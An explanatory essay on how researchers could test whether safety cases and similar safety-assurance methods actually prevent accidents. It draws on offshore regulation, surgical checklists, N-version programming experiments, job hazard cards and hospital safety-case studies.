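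The Aberdeen researchers also asked 21 companies what had shaped their systems for managing safety. Nine said that the regulations had directly influenced them. Ten of the other 12 named the Cullen report as the main influence. Since the Cullen report had recommended safety cases, some of those ten may have been preparing for the regulations before they existed. This makes it hard to choose a starting date. Researchers who choose 1993 put the early preparations in the "before" period, and so underestimate the effect of safety cases. If they choose 1988, they attribute the effects of the emergency valves and every other change since then to safety cases.

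Changes in reporting are another problem. Operators began sending details of leaks to a national database only in October 1992, so there is no comparable series from before the reforms. In 1996, the offshore industry moved to different rules on which accidents to report. Rushby's figure of a 75% fall in reportable accidents covers roughly the decade after safety cases arrived, which includes that change. The fall is probably too large for the new rules to explain entirely, but they could explain some of it.

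Governments also tend to reform an industry just after a disaster, when the figures are likely to improve anyway. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose 200 identical platforms each average two serious leaks a year. By chance, about 11 of them will have five or more leaks this year, with an average of 5.4. If the regulator makes those 11 write safety cases, and these have no effect, the 11 platforms will still average two leaks next year, a fall of 63%.

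The same thing can happen to a whole country. If a disaster like Piper Alpha in 1988 happened once in 25 years on average, Britain would have had a two-in-three chance of avoiding another for ten years with no reform. Leaving 1988 out of the figures doesn't solve the problem, because the regulations were supposed to prevent disasters of that kind. A longer "before" period helps, but it also brings in older technology and different working practices.

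HSE later paid for a study that tried to deal with these problems directly. In 1996, the rules stopped requiring installations to have a certificate of fitness and began requiring an independent expert to verify the equipment on which an installation's safety depends. HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification* set out to estimate what would have happened if the certificates had continued. The researchers couldn't get enough cost data and couldn't separate the effect of verification from everything else that was changing, so they interviewed people in the industry instead and produced a subjective comparison.

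The government's 2020 review of the 2015 Regulations addressed an even narrower question. It compared the costs of the new rules with those of the 2005 version, discussed the benefits only qualitatively, and recommended keeping the new rules. That comparison may be enough to decide whether to keep the amendments, but it can't show what safety cases achieve, because the 2005 rules also required them.

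### Britain, Norway and the United States

Comparing countries over the same years removes some of this difficulty. Better drilling equipment and changes in the oil price affect every country at about the same time, so they can't easily explain why one has fewer accidents than another.

The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, which killed 11 people in the Gulf of Mexico, compared offshore death rates in American and European waters. It reported that from 2004 to 2009, workers were more than four times as likely to die per hour worked in American waters, although many of the same companies operated in both regions. American rules were largely prescriptive at the time, and the commission recommended an approach similar to the North Sea safety case.

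A fourfold difference is too large to ignore, and the overlap between companies makes it harder to attribute it to American safety culture alone. But the Gulf has thousands of platforms, many of them small, old and in shallow water, and some belong to companies that have never worked in the North Sea. The regions also differ in hurricanes, helicopter travel and the use of contractors. The comparison covers only the years after Britain's reform, so we can't tell from it whether European waters were already safer before then.

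Norway makes the result harder to interpret. Its rules, like Britain's, set goals and make companies responsible for meeting them, but its regulator doesn't formally accept a safety case for each platform. Writers disagree about whether Norway counts as a safety case country. If its good record is evidence for safety cases, it is evidence for the features the two systems share. In that case, the document and its formal acceptance, which make up much of the cost in Britain, may not be what matters. The figures cover many thousands of workers but only three countries, which is too few for a statistical test to be of much use.

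### The Chemical Safety Board's doubts

In August 2012, a corroded pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, and caused a large fire. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but can't write regulations, then considered whether California should require safety cases, and its staff thought it should. CSB's *In Wake of Chevron 2012 Pipe Rupture and Fire in Bay Area*, which announced the staff's draft report, cited insurance figures showing that refinery accidents cost at least three times as much in the United States as in other countries.

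The transcript of CSB's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Public Meeting* (2014) records why two of the three board members were not convinced. Beth Rosenberg said that safety cases had improved safety offshore in Britain but not at onshore sites, and quoted Leveson's comment that the available evidence showed "no superior protection" against accidents of this kind. Mark Griffon said that experts' comments showed a need for more study. He also pointed to the age of American refineries, which is another plausible explanation for the insurance figures. The cost of an accident also depends on the size of the refinery and the price of lost production.

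Griffon proposed a delay of 120 days and, according to Richmond Confidential's *Chemical Safety Board moves to postpone vote on refinery recommendations*, asked staff in the motion to answer the questions about "the effectiveness of the safety case model". Missing evidence was therefore one of the stated reasons for the delay. Griffon also wanted to know whether California's regulator could force refineries to fix hazards promptly, and Rosenberg worried that weak regulators and unions would be unable to challenge the companies. Rosenberg had not rejected the idea, however, and KQED's *US Chemical Safety Board Delays Decision on Safety Regulations* (2014) quotes her as "90 percent sure" that she wanted a new regime.

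In November 2014 the CSB unanimously approved its final report, which called on California to strengthen its existing process safety rules. It is easy to read too much into Leveson's statement. Refinery disasters are rare and nobody had run a good comparison, so the available evidence would probably have looked much the same even if safety cases prevented a quarter of refinery disasters.

### Rules that arrive at different times

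A general trend can look like an effect of the method in a before-and-after study, and a difference that existed before the method was introduced can look like one in a comparison between countries. Researchers can deal with both problems by using difference-in-differences, which tests whether the group that got the method improved more than the group that didn't.

Suppose a regulator requires safety cases for platforms in its northern waters in 2030, and for those in its southern waters three years later. The platforms have these numbers of serious leaks per 100 platforms a year:

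| | Before 2030 | 2030 to 2032 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (safety cases from 2030) | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| South (no safety cases yet) | 15 | 11 | −4 |

A before-and-after study of the north would credit safety cases with a fall of eight leaks, or 40%. A comparison of north and south in 2030 to 2032 would conclude that safety cases had made things slightly worse. But leaks in the south fell by four without safety cases. If the north would have improved by the same amount, it would have had 16 leaks, and safety cases prevented four of them:

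(12 − 20) − (11 − 15) = −4

That is a reduction of 25% if "the same amount" means the same number of leaks. If it means the same percentage, the north would have had about 14.7 leaks, and the reduction is only 18%. The data can't show which assumption is right, although several years of earlier records would show whether leaks in the two regions used to rise and fall together. The estimate would also be wrong if the regulator had started with the north because of an unusually bad year there, or if southern operators had begun work on their safety cases early.

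The staggered dates give researchers a second test. If safety cases work, leaks in the south should fall faster once it adopts them in 2033. Another event could produce the same pattern only if it reached each region at about the time safety cases did. The test would be stronger if the regulator chose the order of the regions, or of individual platforms, at random. Every operator would eventually have a safety case, so nobody would be permanently denied a method that most people expect to be useful.

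A natural experiment uses a date or dividing line that someone set for reasons other than research. For example, a chemical site in Britain has to write a safety report, the onshore equivalent of a safety case, if it holds more than a set limit of a dangerous substance, which for chlorine is 25 tonnes. A site with 26 tonnes is probably much like one with 24, except for the report. Researchers who compared sites just above and below the limits would avoid much of the difference between careful and careless firms. However, some firms deliberately keep their stocks below the limit, and only a few sites are close to it.

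California could have provided another comparison. Rafael Moure-Eraso, the CSB's chair, told the Richmond meeting that the state could become a "test bed" for the country. The CSB had counted 125 significant incidents at American refineries in 2012, including 17 in California. If a new regime had halved California's number while the other states' stayed the same, about three years of records on each side of the change would probably have been enough to show it. This assumes that the incidents were a fair guide to disasters and that companies' willingness to report them didn't change. California was also a single state, chosen soon after a bad fire, and any other new Californian policy could have caused the same fall.

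Even a perfect study design would have failed to show whether safety cases prevented major accidents offshore. If HSE had drawn lots to decide when each of the 225 installations needed its safety case, the installations would still have run for only about 560 years in total during the two-and-a-half-year transition. At one major accident per 1,000 installation-years, researchers would probably have had no accidents to compare.

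### Random inspections in California

Where accidents are common, researchers can use random selection to answer questions that had seemed unanswerable, such as whether safety inspections reduce injuries. Inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has been hurt or has complained, so inspected workplaces may look dangerous beforehand and improve afterwards even if the inspection has no effect.

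California's workplace safety regulator chose some workplaces in high-hazard industries at random for inspection. In 2012, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson published a study of 409 workplaces inspected this way between 1996 and 2006. They matched each one with a similar workplace that had been eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. The researchers found no sign that inspections had led to job losses or driven firms out of business.

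The researchers took their injury data from workers' compensation claims. Employers' own injury logs would have been a worse source, because an inspection can lead an employer to record injuries more carefully, which makes the inspection appear to cause them. The claims also already existed, so the researchers didn't have to persuade each firm to hand over its records.

Detecting a 10% reduction takes about 2,800 injuries. Across 818 workplaces, that is fewer than four each over the whole study, which is realistic in a dangerous industry. The result is good evidence that a visit from a regulator can make a workplace safer. This supports one part of the case for safety assurance, since a safety case depends heavily on the regulator who checks it. But most of the injuries were ordinary ones, and an inspector who gets a factory to put a guard on a saw may not reduce the risk of an explosion.

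### Three answers about one checklist

The surgical safety checklist is closer to an assurance method. It is a list of 19 items from the World Health Organization that a surgical team goes through aloud at three points in an operation, confirming such things as the patient's identity and the number of sponges. Like a safety case, it makes people state what they might otherwise assume. Researchers have tested it in two before-and-after studies and one staggered trial, and the results differ:

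| | Eight cities, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 | Norway, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Before and after | Before and after | Staggered, in random order |
| Operations without the checklist | 3,733 | 109,341 | 2,212 |
| Operations with it | 3,955 | 106,370 | 2,263 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% | 1.6% → 1.0% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% | 19.9% → 11.5% |

The 2009 study followed one hospital in each of eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Deaths almost halved, and many countries adopted the checklist. But the hospitals had agreed to take part, staff knew researchers were watching them, and the study had no comparison group to show what would have happened without the checklist.

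Ontario's government then pushed its hospitals to use the checklist and publish how often they did so. Researchers compared the three months before and after its introduction at 101 hospitals and found no significant change in deaths or complications. The study was large enough to rule out an effect as big as the one reported in 2009, though not a modest benefit. It covered nearly 1,500 deaths, and its margin of error ran from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase.

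The Norwegian researchers introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties at two hospitals, one specialty at a time and in random order. Complications fell by more than 40%. Deaths also fell, but there were only about 35 without the checklist and 23 with it, so the difference was not statistically significant. The random order makes it unlikely that a general improvement in surgery caused the whole fall in complications, although five specialties is a small number to randomise.

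The three studies didn't measure quite the same thing. Before anyone used the checklist, complications were five times as common in Norway as in Ontario, which must be partly because the researchers counted different events. Hospitals also used the checklist differently. In the 2009 study and in Norway, researchers helped to introduce it and staff were trained. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in almost every operation, but a nurse can tick every box without the team discussing any of the items. Most likely, the checklist helps when a team uses it seriously, and ordering hospitals to use it achieves much less than the 2009 study alone would suggest.

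Safety cases could easily follow the same pattern, with good results when keen volunteers adopt them and poor ones when everyone is required to. It would be much harder to find out whether they do. At one major accident per 1,000 installation-years, 500 offshore installations would have fewer major accidents in 2,900 years than Ontario's hospitals recorded deaths in six months. A fatal mistake in surgery usually kills the patient within weeks, whereas a design flaw may not cause an explosion for 20 years. A hospital can also start using a checklist on a particular day, but a safety case takes months or years to write, and much of its benefit may come from design changes that engineers can make only once.

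A similar trial would be most promising where there are many separate sites and harm is frequent and well recorded. Hospitals in England already have to write safety cases for some of the software they use, including systems for prescribing drugs, and prescribing errors are common. If the health service wanted a more demanding kind of safety case, it could introduce it a few hospitals at a time, in random order, and count the prescribing errors.

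## Designs that test the steps between the method and the accident

Even a perfect comparison of accident records would take centuries to show whether safety cases prevent offshore explosions. Researchers can learn something sooner by studying the steps between the method and the accident. Engineers overlook flaws, find flaws and change designs far more often than platforms explode, so a study of a few dozen people or projects may record enough of these events to compare.

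If a safety case works by improving the design, its effect on one platform is roughly:

accidents prevented per year = extra flaws found × share that engineers fix × accidents per year that each flaw would have caused

Suppose the safety case reveals four extra flaws, engineers fix half of them, and each would have caused a major accident once every 1,000 years. The safety case then prevents 4 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.002 major accidents a year, or one every 500 years. Researchers could estimate the number of extra flaws from a one-day experiment, and the share that engineers fix from a year or two of design records. But experts would still have to guess how often each flaw would cause an accident.

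Researchers might, for example, narrow the number of flaws to between two and six and the share fixed to between 25% and 75%, while experts' estimates of how often each flaw would cause an accident range from once in 100 years to once in 10,000. The safety case might then prevent an accident anywhere from every 22 years to every 20,000. Most of that uncertainty comes from the accident rate per flaw, which nobody can measure.

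The calculation is more informative if one of the numbers is zero. If engineers never change anything after writing a safety case, the safety case can't prevent accidents by improving the design, however dangerous the flaws are. It might still give a regulator a reason to refuse approval, but researchers would have to test that separately.

### Parts and necessary conditions

Graydon and Holloway suggest testing each requirement of a software standard separately and inferring from the results how well the whole standard works. They call this assessment by parts. An experiment on one technique can show that the technique caused an improvement, while company records seldom can. But researchers first have to work out what each requirement contributes to safety, and this is difficult for a standard such as DO-178C that leaves its argument implicit.

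Good results for each part may not mean a good result for the whole, because several checks may miss the same faults. A technique may also work only in combination with another. For example, checking the requirements for mistakes does little good if the testers keep using the old version.

Graydon and Holloway also describe testing conditions that must hold for a standard to work. For example, assessors presumably have to agree on what each requirement means. If 20 assessors interpreted the same requirement in five different ways, the meaning of a certificate of compliance would depend on who issued it. Even if they all agreed, the standard might still be useless, because a requirement can be clear without making a system safer, such as a rule that engineers must print every document on blue paper. Such a test can expose a problem but can't show that a standard works, since the standard may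 fail for a reason that nobody thought to check.

### A trial with planted flaws

The most direct way to test whether a method helps people find flaws is to give them a system description with known flaws. For example, researchers could describe an airliner's braking system with ten deliberate mistakes, such as a missing fire hazard or a single sensor that feeds both the main and the backup controls. They would randomly assign volunteers to write a short safety case or fill in a hazard log, give everyone the same time limit, and count how many of the ten mistakes each person found. Random assignment avoids the main weakness of comparisons between companies, which is that more careful engineers may choose one method over the other.

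Counting only the planted flaws would reward people who object to everything, so researchers also have to count false alarms. The average results per person might be:

| | Safety case | Hazard log |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found, out of ten | 6 | 5 |
| False alarms | 12 | 3 |
| Reports that someone has to check | 18 | 8 |

If each report takes five hours to check, finding one more flaw with the safety case takes another 50 hours of checking. That is worthwhile if the flaw could set an aircraft on fire. Someone who doesn't know which group wrote which report should review the false alarms, because a few may be real mistakes that the researchers made by accident.

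A difference of one flaw is hard to detect because some people are much better at this task than others. If individual totals have a standard deviation of two flaws, the usual 5% significance and 80% power require this many people in each group:

2 × (2.80 × 2 / 1)² = about 63

With ten people in each group, the trial would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would need fewer people if each person used both methods, on different designs. If three-quarters of the variance comes from lasting differences in ability, about 16 people would be enough, instead of 126. But what people learn from writing a safety case can affect how they later fill in the hazard log, so the results may depend on which method they use first.

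Students are much easier to recruit than professionals, but they may respond differently to a safety method. A structured method could help a student who doesn't know where to look and only slow down an experienced engineer. Or it could help the engineer more, because the engineer has more knowledge to apply. Professionals who volunteer may also be unusual, and few will have time to write a full-scale safety case for an experiment. The trial would therefore use a system small enough for one person to keep in mind, although a written argument may be most useful for larger systems.

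Volunteers in such a trial also know they are looking for flaws, whereas people who write real safety cases usually have to show that a system is safe. Researchers could test Leveson's concern about confirmation bias by telling half the volunteers to show that the brakes are safe and the other half to look for flaws. If both groups found the same number of flaws, the bias would look like a smaller problem, at least for people with no career or contract at stake.

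### Programs that failed together

The best-known experiment of this general kind tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. In N-version programming, several people write separate programs from the same specification, and a computer runs them all and takes a majority vote. If each of three programs fails once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together about three times in a million runs. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the flaps and slats on its A310, and Swedish railways used the same idea for signals.

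Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

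Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. Two or more actually failed together 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked only one of these cases. Each shared fault involved students from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Most of the students had little professional experience, but the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with other programs.

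Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of these faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their critics had counted faults without testing whether programs failed together. They added that a NASA-led group that included one of the critics had since tested 20 programs from four universities. The group's development process was close to the one the critics preferred, and its programs didn't fail independently either.

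Voting still helped. On average, a single program in the original experiment failed about 700 times in a million tests, and a group of three failed about 40 times. But at those individual failure rates, a group of three would have failed only about once if the programs had failed independently. An engineer who assumed independence would have expected the system to be about 40 times as reliable as it was.

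Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied, and their longest program had only 1,004 lines. Their experiment is strong evidence against assuming independence, but it can't provide a figure to replace that assumption for an aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, point out that experiments can't establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

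The result also matters for standards that rely on several checks, because the checks may miss the same problems, just as the programs failed together. Knight and Leveson cite a later study of eight programs by Shimeall and Leveson, in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They suggest that people who design tests may overlook the same cases as the programmers.

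Cost was once a big obstacle to such experiments. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have started experimenting with many programs written to the same specification. Programs from one model may well share that model's mistakes, so researchers would again need to count how often the programs fail together.

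### NASA's test of an aviation standard

NASA's Langley Research Center studied software reliability in a series of projects between 1977 and 1994. The last was the Guidance and Control Software project, which took some of its requirements from the Viking missions to Mars. According to *Plan for Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, 2013), the studies aimed to find out how software fails and to improve how engineers develop avionics software and estimate its reliability.

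In *An evaluation of a DO-178A software development process*, Shagnea and Hayhurst describe a plan to build three versions of the same program, called Mercury, Earth and Pluto, following an early edition of the aviation standard, and report preliminary results for Pluto. The project later moved to the next edition, DO-178B, and planned a case study of two versions.

Because researchers ran the project themselves, they could record mistakes that a company might keep private or never write down. They did not plan a version built without the standard, however, so the project could show when developers found their mistakes but not how many more they would have made or missed otherwise. Even with such a version, two or three programs would be too few to separate the effect of the standard from differences between the programmers.

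Instructors have also used the project's documents to teach DO-178B. The standard requires a great deal of documentation, which companies normally keep confidential, but *Guidance and Control Software Project Data* made this project's documents public.

### Experiments on arguments and assessors

Researchers can sometimes use existing data to check a condition that a method needs in order to work. For example, translating safety arguments into formal logic for a computer to check is useful only if real arguments contain formal fallacies, which are errors in the form of the reasoning, such as using the conclusion as a premise. Graydon reviewed the 45 fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues had found in three published safety cases. The fallacies included irrelevant reasons, ambiguous wording and missing evidence, but none was strictly formal.

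Graydon gives an example of a mistake that a computer can miss. A program takes as premises that banks are next to rivers and that the fictional Desert Bank is a bank, and it proves that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The argument is formally valid, but it uses "bank" in two senses, and only someone who knows what the words mean will notice the mistake.

Three safety cases are too few to show that formal fallacies are rare, and the reviewers may have missed some. Rushby, who has proposed formalising safety arguments, reports that automated provers have found subtle flaws in his own proofs. He also wants experiments to settle whether the idea is worthwhile. Graydon proposed five measurements that would help:

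- how much time reviewers save, and how many formal fallacies they miss, when they check the logic by hand or leave it to a computer
- how long it takes to translate an argument into formal logic
- how quickly and accurately managers, engineers and assessors read each version
- how many mistakes people make when they adapt a standard argument to their own system, with and without a tool that checks their work
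- how long assessors take to judge whether evidence is strong enough, and how far they agree.

Each study would test one benefit or drawback, much like the claims in Graydon's later template. A computer might find every formal fallacy, but the system could still become less safe if managers could no longer follow the argument and made bad changes as a result. Graydon proposed these studies but didn't run them.

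Holloway and Johnson (2014), in *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence*, planned to study the people who approve systems. Critics of goal-based standards say that regulators would have to understand every possible technique and be able to judge unfamiliar arguments. Holloway and Johnson suggest asking American and European aviation regulators about their education, training and daily work, then testing three hypotheses:

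- Regulators know enough to assess compliance with current standards.
- They don't know enough to judge which of two arguments for the same conclusion is stronger.
- They don't know enough to assess a safety argument that doesn't rely on compliance with current standards.

Holloway and Johnson think the first hypothesis is almost certainly true in aviation. The other two matter more for safety cases, since a regulator who can't recognise a weak argument is unlikely to stop a dangerous system. To test them fairly, researchers would need arguments that are realistic but simple enough to have a right answer. Holloway and Johnson present only a plan, and they doubt that many regulators would take part. They think other people might stand in for regulators in the comparison of arguments, but poor performance by engineering students would be weak evidence about experienced certifiers.

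Experts could also use McDermid's way of testing integrity levels to compare two standards, preferring the one that leaves fewer serious doubts. Some doubts are about the requirements, such as whether engineers know how bad weather or volcanic ash affects a radar, and others are about whether the software meets those requirements. McDermid worked out a small part of such an analysis for DO-178C but didn't carry out the comparison. Like the fault-freeness experiment that Rushby and colleagues suggested, the comparison would depend heavily on experts' beliefs, and a doubt that no expert had thought of wouldn't affect the result.

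### Comparing explanations of how a method works

Testing single steps is useful only if researchers pick steps that matter. Habli and colleagues therefore want them to start with a process theory, which explains how a method changes what people do. For example, an engineer writing a safety case might notice that no test supports one of its claims and raise this with the designer, who might then add a sensor. A variance theory is only a claim that one thing changes with another, for instance that engineers who write safety cases are more aware of risks.

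Researchers could manage without process theories if they could afford to run hundreds of experiments. They can run very few on large engineering projects, so they need such theories to work out which experiments could change their minds. Habli and colleagues recommend comparing at least two rival theories, because almost any result can seem to fit a theory that has no competitor.

Suppose one theory is that writing a safety case makes engineers reconsider their designs, and it implies that a design changes as a result in half of all projects. A rival theory is that engineers write safety cases only to satisfy the regulator, and it implies such a change in one project in 20. Researchers follow ten projects and find a change in exactly one. The chance of that result is about 1% under the first theory and 32% under the second, so it strongly favours the second, and researchers can obtain it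 without waiting for an accident. Real theories are seldom this precise, though, and both could be wrong.

Results can also improve a theory without deciding between it and a rival. Habli and colleagues imagine a study finding that safety cases help only if their writers expect a rigorous review. Another might find that designers act on a contradiction in the argument only if they respect the person who found it. Each result would help researchers choose the next study. Habli and colleagues would start by testing the beliefs that contribute most to people's acceptance of safety cases, because it would matter most if one of those were false.

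Habli and colleagues' own example is a chain for aircraft software that starts with a safety case, a hazard log or DO-178C records and leads through better understanding to fewer safety events over five years. They draw it as a logic model, a diagram that social scientists use to show how they expect a programme to produce its results. The hazard log and the DO-178C records leave the argument implicit, so they are good comparisons for the safety case. The model also uses the idea, from a British defence standard, that unfamiliar problems and solutions need more argument and evidence. For that reason, they expect the benefit to depend on the system.

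Measuring engineers' understanding of hazards as well as counting safety events could show which step failed. If engineers understood the hazards better but the number of events didn't fall, perhaps nobody acted on what they had learned. If the number fell without any improvement in understanding, something else was probably responsible.

The study would still need dozens of safety events to detect a halving, and several projects for each method. Interviewing 30 engineers from one project would show how well that team understood the hazards, but an unusually good understanding might be due to their chief engineer rather than the safety case. Habli and colleagues offered the model as an example and expected such a study to be expensive. They think observing a single method on a real project is more practical.

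### A card that workers fill in before a job

Researchers have already run a test of this kind on a safety practice much simpler than a safety case. Before starting a job, many construction workers and miners fill in a card called a "Take 5". They tick boxes about basic precautions and list the hazards and how they will control them. Havinga, Shire and Rae (2022), in *Should We Cut the Cards?*, studied these cards on an Australian construction project with about 80 workers.

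They began by listing how the cards could make work safer. Filling one in might lead workers to change their plan for the job, make them more alert, or teach them about hazards over time. Managers might also learn about dangers from the completed cards. The site's managers then changed the rules in phases, so that researchers could watch the same people do similar work with and without the cards:

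| Phase | Average cards per day |
|---|---|
| Usual practice | about 5 |
| Three cards per worker per day | 101 |
| Cards optional | 8.7 |
| Cards banned | 0 reported |
| Cards optional again | 11.0 |

A researcher visited the site three times a week during the three-month first phase, which gave workers time to get used to being watched. The researchers never saw anyone change a plan because of a card. They did see workers change plans for other reasons, for example by going back for a different tool after looking at the site. They also recorded signs of alertness, such as testing equipment and watching out for a colleague, and found no difference between the phases.

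The way workers used the cards helps to explain this. Many filled them in before reaching the site, and some left cards with future dates in the canteen. Sometimes one person filled in the cards for a whole group. Workers often listed precautions they didn't take and took others they hadn't listed. Nobody on the site systematically read the cards for new hazards.

During the ban, one crew filled in cards anyway because the job was risky and they wanted protection from blame. When heavy pipes later fell from a crane, managers told the same crew to fill in a card again, for the same reason. Many workers thought the cards were useful for other people or other jobs, but nobody found them helpful for the job they were doing.

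Havinga and colleagues conclude that the cards have no plausible way of improving safety. They have strong evidence that workers don't normally use the cards to plan a job, but it can't rule out an occasional benefit. If the researchers had watched workers fill in 100 cards without seeing a change of plan, the true rate of changes could still have been as high as 3%, which at 101 cards a day would mean three better plans a day.

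The measure of alertness was also rough. The researchers put any behaviour they saw more than 50 times in a phase into the top category, so a fall from 200 to 60 wouldn't have shown up. Some of these behaviours, such as putting on sunscreen, had little to do with serious accidents. The study was too short to test whether the cards teach new workers about hazards.

Havinga and colleagues argue that conditions for using the cards were close to ideal. The managers believed in the cards, the workers had agreed to use them properly for a short time, and a researcher was watching. If the workers misused the cards even then, as supporters might argue, a company that adopts the method should probably expect the same. The researchers also point out that earlier cards were simpler and grew because companies wanted written proof that workers had taken care, so if supporters proposed a simpler card,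 it might grow in the same way.

The findings probably apply to similar cards elsewhere. They are much weaker evidence about safety cases, which engineers may work on for months and which can influence a design before anyone builds it. But researchers could ask the same questions about a safety case: whether engineers wrote it before the important decisions, whether the system matches what it describes, and whether anyone changed a plan because of it.

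### Safety cases in nine hospitals

Between 2011 and 2016, clinical teams in British hospitals wrote safety cases for parts of patient care, such as prescribing drugs, handing patients over between shifts and treating sepsis. The Health Foundation, the charity that funded the work, hoped safety cases would help clinicians think about risk in a more structured way. It also warned that they could become a paper exercise or that the wrong people might write them.

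Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, evaluated the programme at nine hospital sites. They conducted 143 interviews with team members, programme leaders and senior managers, spent more than 850 hours observing the work, and analysed 13 safety cases. Another team was supposed to write a safety case but didn't manage to.

The teams found hazards they hadn't known about, even in places where they had worked for years. Where a safety case gave the number of hazards, it ranged from 5 to 99, with a median of 22. Teams fixed some of the problems themselves, such as poor communication and unclear responsibilities. They could do little about staff shortages or computer systems that didn't work together, and some of these problems were beyond the control of even the hospital's board.

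None of the 13 safety cases made a clear, well-supported claim that care was safe, and none explicitly discussed whether the team had reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable. One team found 99 ways its process could fail and concluded that the process needed a radical redesign. Some teams used their safety cases to ask senior managers for help, and the managers then had to decide whether to spend money on a danger that had not yet hurt anyone or on one that already had. Some managers also feared that a safety case would draw money to one part of the hospital while worse problems elsewhere got less attention.

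The study is fairly good evidence that preparing a safety case can help people understand their own system, but weaker evidence that they then make it safer. Some teams claimed improvements, but statistical analysis didn't always support their claims, and Liberati and colleagues couldn't determine whether safety cases had made patients safer.

It is also unclear how much of the better understanding came from the safety case itself. Participants particularly valued mapping each step of a patient's care and looking for ways it could fail. Hospitals can do both without writing a safety case, and the study had no comparison group that did only those two things. The teams did worst on the claim that the system is safe and the argument for it, which are the parts that distinguish a safety case from a hazard analysis. Some senior managers couldn't see what safety cases added to the risk registers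 they already had.

Sujan and Habli, who both worked on the programme, nevertheless argue in *Changing the patient safety mindset* (2023) that safety cases would be a valuable addition to patient safety. The poor results could have arisen because most clinicians have no training in safety engineering and these teams had to fit the work around their normal jobs. Professional safety engineers might have written much better arguments.

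The hospitals also had no regulator who could reject a weak safety case or insist on changes. The study therefore didn't test whether safety cases work by keeping dangerous systems out of use, which is half of the argument for them in the offshore industry. Even a strict regulator would have less power over a hospital than over an offshore platform. The regulator can keep a new platform shut until the operator fixes the problems, but closing an emergency department would put other patients in danger.

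## Why few of these studies have been carried out

Studies like those of the job cards and the hospital safety cases are uncommon. Safety researchers often propose new methods but seldom study whether these make anyone safer. In *The state of practice in system safety research evaluation*, Rae, Nicholson and Alexander (2010) classified two years of papers from a System Safety conference run by the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body. They found a few observational papers with strong evaluation and many papers that gave engineers unevaluated guidance.

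Most of the guidance papers also left out information others would need to evaluate them later. If a paper describes a new hazard analysis but doesn't say who should carry it out, what they need to know about the design or what results to expect, and another team tries the method and misses a hazard, the inventor can reply that the team used it wrongly. *Matching research goals and methods in system safety engineering* (2010), a companion paper by the same three researchers, says that their field had a "poor track record" of choosing suitable research methods and evaluating the answers convincingly.

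Other reviews have measured the problem. Alexander cites Vilela and colleagues' review of research that combines safety analysis with writing a system's requirements. Only 23% of the papers had a compelling empirical evaluation, and 16% had none. The reviewers gave 31 papers (54%) a score of zero for relevance to industry, because students or academics had tested the proposal on a toy example. Martins and Gorschek's review of research on requirements for safety-critical systems found that 95% of studies had only weak evidence that engineers could use the technique in practice. Half of the studies each discussed an approach that none of the others mentioned.

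Both reviews were about requirements, so these figures can't be applied directly to safety cases. The reviews also aren't fully independent, since Martins and Gorschek worked on both. But the figures are consistent with what Alexander found when looking for good examples of ten kinds of safety research to show to other researchers. Alexander's favourite example came from safety engineering for only one kind, reviews of other people's research. The example of a study comparing rival theories was about staff turnover. Alexander had no example of a paper that presented a new method with suitable modesty, although papers on new methods are very common. Another researcher might have chosen differently, but Alexander has worked in the field for years and had good reason to search thoroughly.

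### Cost, access and skills

Researchers have several explanations for the shortage, most of them based on opinion rather than data. The most obvious is a lack of resources. Habli and colleagues list insufficient funding and the amount of labour among the obstacles to evaluating safety cases, but don't estimate how much of either a study would need. The hospital evaluation, one of the few completed studies, took more than 850 hours of observation, which is a lot of work for a university team.

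Such studies would cost very little compared with the methods themselves. The Aberdeen researchers estimate that by the end of 1995, Britain's offshore industry had spent more than £1 billion because of the safety case regulations. One-thousandth of that would have paid for over £1 million of research. The industry as a whole could clearly have afforded some studies, but it is harder to decide who should pay for them.

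Suppose a £1 million study would show 50 operators which parts of a safety case they could safely drop, saving each of them £100,000. The study would save the industry £5 million, but any operator that paid for it alone would lose £900,000, so each would rather wait for another to pay. A regulator or trade association could solve this by charging each operator a small share, but someone has to organise it. Habli and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could persuade industry to fund the kind of study they propose.

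Limited access to companies is a better-supported explanation, because confidentiality has visibly affected the research. The team that searched 20 years of literature for objections to safety arguments ended up with only six arguments. There is also some evidence that too few professionals volunteer. The studies described so far had 27 students write programs and 31 students judge arguments, surveyed 21 experts and interviewed 19 practitioners. A trial with planted flaws might need 126 people. However, these small samples don't prove that professionals refused to take part. Some researchers may have used students because they were easy to recruit.

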